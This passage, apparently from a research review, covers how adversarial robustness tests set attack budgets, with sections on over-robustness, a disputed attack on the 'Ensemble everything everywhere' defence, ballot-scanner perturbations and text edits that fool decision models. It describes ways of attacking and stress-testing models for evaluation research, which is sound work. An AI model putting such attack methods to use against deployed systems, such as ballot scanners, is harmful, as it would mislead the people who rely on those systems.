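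Conflicting labels probably don't explain all of the lost accuracy. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, reports that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 87.9% with a training budget of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. The biggest drop comes between 4/255 and 8/255, where most images still show their original object, so larger budgets probably also make training harder in some other way.

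### Training that allows the label to change

Addepalli and colleagues try to separate perturbations that keep the true label from those that change it, and train on each kind differently. For perturbation budgets up to 12/255, their method is close to ordinary adversarial training. As the budget rises from 12/255 to 16/255, the method alternates between two procedures.

For images that keep their label, the attack raises the network's loss but is penalised for changing the picture's appearance. The penalty uses LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity that matches people's judgements better than pixel distances do. The network then learns to give the perturbed image the same prediction as the original.

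For label-changing images, the attack has no such penalty. Attacks on robust networks tend to add visible features of another class, so a large perturbation of this kind may change what the image shows. The network's target for the attacked image is a weighted average of its predictions for the original and for a version perturbed at least as much. If the network gives the original a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and gives the perturbed version 30% and 60%, then a weight of 0.8 on the original makes the target 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". The network may therefore become less certain as the frog starts to look like a deer.

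On a large CIFAR-10 network, this method did better than AWP at both budgets, and the two had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. The last row uses two gradient-free attacks, which Addepalli and colleagues chose because such attacks rarely change what an image shows.

| Test | AWP | Label-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
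| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Attacks without gradients, 16/255 | 30.9% | 35.3% |

They also removed both label-aware parts from a smaller network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, but robust accuracy against a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. We'd expect this if the standard test rewards over-robustness at 16/255. Nobody labelled the perturbed images, so we can't tell how much of the 2.2-point gain came from mistakes.

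The method's main weakness is its lack of human labels. It uses the network's own predictions to represent what people would see, so if those predictions don't reflect a real change, training will reinforce the error. The results for images of different contrast provide some indirect support. The researchers observed that perturbations change the apparent class of low-contrast images sooner, and their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images, where the original label is more likely to remain correct.

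More recent methods also adjust training without asking people. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's scores changed less when an attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that adversarial training pushes the network to treat perturbations as noise and ignore the information in them. Their remedy makes the scores change in proportion to the perturbation, but the perturbed image keeps its original label. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the network's confidence to set each image's perturbation budget and soften its label, but confidence doesn't measure whether the object has changed.

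Rauter and colleagues did use human labels. They had ten people label 500 automatically altered MNIST digits and included these digits in each round of adversarial training. The network's agreement with people on the hand-altered digits rose from 57.9% to 71.0%, while its accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.3 fell from 88.9% to 79.0%. When they instead added the automatically altered digits only after adversarial training had finished, agreement was 67.0% if the digits had human labels and 28.0% if the program had assigned the labels. Human labels helped, but even with them in every round, agreement stayed below the 80.0% the network had reached before any adversarial training.

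### Networks that ignore much larger changes

A sensible perturbation budget won't remove over-robustness altogether, because networks are also insensitive to changes far outside any budget. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) turned a photograph of a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier while an ImageNet network kept classifying it as a goose with high confidence. Their method moves the image towards the terrier in small steps at right angles to the gradient, so that the score barely changes, and corrects any loss of confidence along the way. It worked on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

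*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies perturbations that must exceed a minimum size without changing a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a network kept its correct label and near-total confidence on every tested image after changes of L2 length 16, about 32 times the usual limit. A second network, which the attack hadn't targeted, recognised only 48.5% of the images, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the targeted network. Adversarial training didn't help, and across the defences tested, robustness to small perturbations was almost uncorrelated with resistance to this attack.

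Many of Borji's images become coloured noise. If people can't name any object in them, keeping the old label isn't an over-robust mistake, although the network's confidence is still misplaced. The terrier example is a clearer failure because the new image has an obvious correct label.

### Over-robust graph networks

The same problem arises with data that people can't judge by eye. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and links. The attack budget is usually the number of links an attacker may add or remove. Most nodes have few links, so even with a small budget an attacker can replace all of a node's neighbours.

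In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) had no human judge to decide the true classes, so they generated graphs from known probabilities. This let them calculate the best possible classifier exactly and use its answer as the true class. Their graphs have 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being linked if they share a class and a 0.15% chance if they don't, so a link multiplies the odds that they share a class by 4.2.

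If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, and its features are ignored, the odds favour its own class by 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1. Two new links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class more likely, so the node's label-changing distance is three links.

The table shows how often the true class changes when the node's features alone identify that class 68% of the time, and its features and links together identify it 92% of the time.

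| Links added to nodes of the other class | Share of nodes whose true class changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| Two more than the node already has | 99.4% |

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness as the share of a network's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the true class changes. If a network withstands changes to 50% of a node's links on average, but only 35 of those percentage points come before the true class changes, its over-robustness is 1 − 35/50 = 30%. For a common design, the graph convolutional network, they measured 30.3% when the node features were less informative and the attack could change up to as many links as the node had. A stronger attack gave 11.4%, so the figure depends heavily on the attack.

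These graph networks are over-robust partly because they predict from features and links alone, while the best classifier also uses the known classes of a node's neighbours. Adding label propagation, which spreads known classes along the links, reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

On Cora-ML, a real citation graph, nodes with a single link typically kept their predicted class through more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they can't confirm it because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a real graph. Extra limits on the attacker may not solve the problem, since *AHSG* (2024) reports that an attack can change a node's meaning even when it preserves the graph's overall distribution of links per node.

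Over-robustness doesn't necessarily change which network looks best. On the generated graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that under strong attacks, the networks ranked in the same order whether or not the ranking accounted for changes in the true class. Under weak attacks, the order could change significantly.

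## How should a robustness test set and report its attack budget?

A fair attack budget depends on what the attacker can change and what they have to leave intact. Researchers rarely agree on a single figure, so a test is more useful if it reports accuracy at many budgets. Testers should also check that the altered inputs they count as failures still deserve their original labels. They should run the attack with no limit too, because this can expose a broken attack, even though it reveals nothing about the model.

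### Running the attack without a limit

Carlini and colleagues give researchers two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. The first is to limit the attacker, because no defence could stop an unlimited one from corrupting the network's weights or turning the picture into something else. Stating the limit also makes a claim of robustness possible to refute. An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limit its designers stated. The second is to remove the limit and confirm that the attack then succeeds on every input.

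The second piece of advice is to test the attack by running it with no limit on perturbation size. By the boundary argument, every image has a successful perturbation of some size, so if the attack doesn't find one, its search is faulty and may have missed smaller perturbations too.

A related check is to raise the attack's budget, which should never make the attack less successful, because a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one allows. Carlini and colleagues also note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so an attack that needs a longer median perturbation is missing shorter ones.

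In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe attacks that failed both checks. They trained networks to decide from 40-by-50-pixel scans whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, or the reverse. The table shows the robust accuracy of one network on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. APGD is the self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent used in AutoAttack.

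| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, usual loss | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, usual loss | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| APGD, loss based on the difference in scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first attack left 16.6% of the bubbles correctly classified even when it could redraw the whole image. The second did worse as its budget grew. The cause was gradient masking, although nobody had added a defence. The gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero, as in the case Croce and Hein described. When the loss used the difference between the scores instead, the same search fooled the network on every bubble at a budget of 4/255.

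A failed check doesn't show how wrong the results at ordinary budgets are. On another ballot network, APGD with the usual loss reduced accuracy to 0% at 64/255, but accuracy rose back to 45.3% at 255/255. At 16/255 and 32/255, however, its results were within half a percentage point of the corrected attack's.

### Accuracy at every budget

A graph of robust accuracy against the budget makes such faults easy to see. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and the graph should extend to budgets large enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

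One way to plot robust accuracy against attack budget is to search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Suppose a model correctly classifies eight of ten images, and the smallest perturbations found for those eight have L2 lengths of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of zero, 50% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. One search per image gives the whole curve, whereas an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each point. Because the search may miss shorter perturbations, the curve is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

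In 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned this approach into a benchmark. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. For every image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack in a group found. They chose the groups to be as strong as possible within a set budget of up to 12,000 passes through the model per image.

The ranking depended heavily on the budget. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the range of budgets tested. Under L∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another 58.9%, but the second did better at larger budgets.

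To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that withstands, on each image, the largest perturbation any tested model withstood. The second of those two models scores slightly higher on this measure, 60.4% to 59.5%.

This ranking can reward over-robustness, because the attacks use the original labels at every perturbation size. Someone reading the curves can ignore budgets that seem too large, but the area under a curve combines them all into one number.

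The benchmark also uses only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly assess defences that mask gradients. It doesn't replace AutoAttack at the standard budgets. On 13 models that weren't used to choose the attacks, the new attack groups lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack under L2, but by 0.2 points less under L∞.

Even a full curve covers only one norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 under L∞ ranked sixteenth under L2. The same budget can also allow very different perturbations. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an L1 budget of 4 lets an attacker change four values from minimum to maximum or change all 3,072 values by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

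Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed but also limited the change to any single value. They tested 18 combinations of three attacks with ordinary networks and datasets. With a limit of 32/255 or less, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80%. We therefore can't tell from an L1 budget alone whether an attack changed a few pixels drastically or many pixels slightly. The limit's effect on attack success varied more for networks with adversarial training.

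### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A budget also has to be enforced correctly, and even experienced researchers can get this wrong. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which copies an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. They reported that, without adversarial training, it reached robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255.

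An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for a chosen class produced pictures with recognisable features of that class. This suggested that attacks could follow the model's gradients.

Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported an attack that cut the defence's accuracy to almost zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explained that their attack had exceeded the budget. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change a pixel by up to 8/255 from the previous round's output, not from the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255.

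After 16 rounds, the effective budget was already above 0.5, enough to turn any picture grey. Near-zero accuracy at that budget would be unsurprising for any classifier, so the result couldn't show that this one was weak at a budget of 8/255.

The evaluators accepted the correction. A new version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, with results from a second group, kept every perturbed image within 8/255 of the original. Each middle row below adds one improvement to the attack in the row above it.

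| Attack within 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a copy that simply averages the predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and the second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

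The defence was therefore much weaker than it had appeared under AutoAttack, but stronger than reported in the first evaluation. The test used 100 images from each dataset, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points.

The result also shows that success with an unlimited budget doesn't prove an attack is reliable at a small one. Large perturbations had produced recognisable pictures, yet attacks that followed the gradients still missed adversarial examples at 8/255. The evaluators used a stricter check at that budget. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an image with a different label within the budget, then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation. The attack found such an image only 60% of the time.

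The evaluators now save the final images and measure the perturbations with a separate program to avoid repeating their own mistake. The limit applies only to these final images, so the second group's attack is legitimate even though it starts with three times the budget before shrinking it to 8/255.

Fort replied that the evaluators had tested a demonstration version of the defence. He measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. This is compatible with the 13.6% because the models differ, but it is a preliminary figure from the defence's own designer.

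Fort's other objection was that some of the successful attacks within 8/255 had also changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two such images, one altered from a house to a road and the other from the sea to a mountain. Offered a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. This is weak evidence, because Fort picked the images, restricted the answers and gives no vote counts. The effect is still plausible, because Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at the same budget on CIFAR-10. But even if 28% of the CIFAR-10 failures were invalid, as in their count, removing them would raise the defence's robust accuracy only from 11% to about 15%.

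### What a real attacker has to preserve

A budget of 8/255 suits an attacker who has to start from a given picture and change it without anyone noticing. Few real attackers work this way, as Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They sorted attackers by what each has to preserve and found no convincing security problem that required undetectable changes.

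A small attack budget is unrealistic for some attackers because it excludes most of what they would do, so a model can pass the test and still be easy to fool. Someone trying to get a pirated film past a filter has to keep it watchable but can crop it or add a border. A spammer can write a completely new message as long as it still advertises the product. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

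Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits don't match real threats well, but defend these limits as precise enough to support careful work. They also argue that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker.

The ballot study shows that an attack's success at a given budget can depend on whether the attacker controls the pixels directly. Mahmood and colleagues imagine a criminal who has taken over a ballot printer and alters the blank bubbles so that a machine reads them as filled. With a budget of 16/255, the digital attack fooled one network on all 500 blank bubbles. After printing and scanning, the network classified all 500 correctly, because those steps had destroyed the pattern. A linear classifier was still wrong about every printed bubble. The attacks didn't account for the printer's effects, so one that did might also fool the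 first network.

This attacker has to hide the changes, since voters would notice marks on a blank ballot. Mahmood and colleagues judged by eye that changes of 16/255 are invisible on paper. The attacker also has no use for making the network read filled bubbles as blank, because voters fill in the bubbles after the ballots are printed. At 16/255, another of the networks had a robust accuracy of 50% in the digital test because it classified every filled bubble correctly and every blank one as filled. The only attack useful to this attacker, making blank bubbles read as filled, therefore succeeded every time.

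The success rate that matters also depends on the purpose. Suppose candidate A has 45% of the ballots, candidate B has 43%, and 12% of voters leave that contest blank. The printer puts an altered bubble next to B's name on every ballot, and the machine reads it as filled 10% of the time. B gains 1.2 percentage points from the blank ballots. The machine reads votes for both candidates on 4.5% of the ballots. If 30% of those voters submit their ballot anyway, as Mahmood and colleagues assume in a similar example, A loses 1.35 points. B then wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, although the machine's robust accuracy on blank bubbles is 90%.

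### Contests without a budget

Another way to avoid an unrealistic budget is to let the attacker submit any image and ask people what it shows. Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest with these rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018).

Defenders submit a model that distinguishes birds from bicycles and can decline to answer. Attackers submit any picture, whether or not it started as an ordinary photograph. People then label the picture, and it counts only if they all label it a bird or all label it a bicycle. A single confident mistake on such a picture defeats the model. The model also has to answer most ordinary pictures correctly, so it can't win by always declining.

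These rules prevent both unfair results that a norm budget allows. Turning the image into a grey square doesn't count as a successful attack, and a model loses if it confidently answers "bird" after an attacker has repainted the bird as a bicycle.

But requiring unanimity would discard many images that most people can read. If five people each recognise an object 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five will be right only 77% of the time. The contest also produces a win or a loss instead of a score, so it can't show that one defeated model makes far fewer mistakes than another. And it is harder to repeat than an automatic test because people have to label the submissions.

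### Budgets for financial records

For data other than images, the attacker's limits can be easier to write down. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect payment fraud or predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. They rescaled the numerical fields to a standard deviation of 1, and their main attack could then change each input by up to 0.1. They then added two more limits.

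First, the altered record must be valid. A card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and the monthly payment on a loan must match its amount, interest rate and length. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a payment of $332.14. If the attacker raises the amount to $11,000, the payment must rise to $365.36, or a simple check will reject the record.

The second limit is that attackers can change only the fields they control. A borrower chooses how much to ask for and states an income, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

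Zeng and colleagues compared ways of enforcing these limits on a neural network. The table shows the average number of records, over three training runs, that changed the network's prediction and passed the validity checks. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and the loans come from Lending Club, a US lending company.

| How the attack handles the limits | IEEE-CIS | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them, and the test discards invalid records afterwards | 0 | 3.7 |
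| Repairs the record after every step | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Repairs the record and changes only the attacker's fields | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack made the loan model look almost unharmed. Its score for ranking risky loans was 0.306, compared with 0.308 without an attack. But an attack restricted to valid records from the start changed the predictions for about a tenth of the test loans. Shirian and colleagues found a similar effect with images. The attack's success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower when oversized changes were reduced afterwards than when the limit was enforced during the search.

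Restricting the attacker to certain fields removed nearly all the successful attacks on the payments, which suggests that the network relied mainly on fields that attackers can't change. On the loans, the number of successful attacks rose. An attacker with fewer options can't have more valid attacks available, so the less restricted search's count of 2,071 must be too low. That search changed about as many predictions as the restricted one, but over a quarter of its successes were invalid records.

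These limits are more realistic than a norm alone, but as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, the budget of 0.1 doesn't measure what a change would cost the attacker in money. A change can also alter a record's true label even when the record stays valid. Someone who borrows less may be more likely to repay, so the changed prediction may be correct.

### Attack success after a label check

Testers can check the labels of the inputs that fool a model, whatever the budget. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DecisionRobust* for decision models, which return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of written text. They generated 10,093 altered inputs for 1,332 test cases by attacking one such model, Jev, and then tried the same inputs on five others. The changes ranged from misspellings to rewritten sentences and altered sensor readings.

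Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered each altered question without seeing the reference answer. An attack passed the check only if both models still gave the reference answer. The table shows the share of test cases on which at least one attack succeeded, counting only cases the attacked model had answered correctly beforehand.

| Model | Before the label check | After the label check |
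|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check lowered the attack success rate by 42% to 74%. It also changed the ranking, as Bosun looked the most robust before the check but was the second easiest to fool after it. The effect was largest on tasks where a small edit can reverse the answer. On one such task, which requires choosing the relevant passage and depends on words such as "not", the success rate against Jev fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

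The check made less difference for images altered by up to 8/255. It lowered the success rate against the three models used to construct the attacks by about a fifth, for example from 77.7% to 62.8%. This is roughly consistent with the 28% of failures on CIFAR-10 that Bartoldson and colleagues attributed to invalid images, although the images, models and judges were different. Claude Sonnet 5 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the second checker for the images altered by up to 8/255.

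Language models can misjudge what a person would answer. The check therefore discards a genuine mistake when an edit confuses a checker but wouldn't confuse a person, and keeps an unfair one when an edit destroys the meaning but both checkers still guess the original answer. The check also doesn't detect over-robust mistakes, which the test still counts as resisting the attack.

For the final benchmark, Lan and colleagues also had people review every text edit they kept, except changes to sensor readings. They tested the resulting 141 altered texts on 30 models, 24 of which had not been used to select the edits. The edits fooled each of those 24 models at least 11.4% of the time. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of valid edits, because Lan and colleagues favoured edits that fooled several models.
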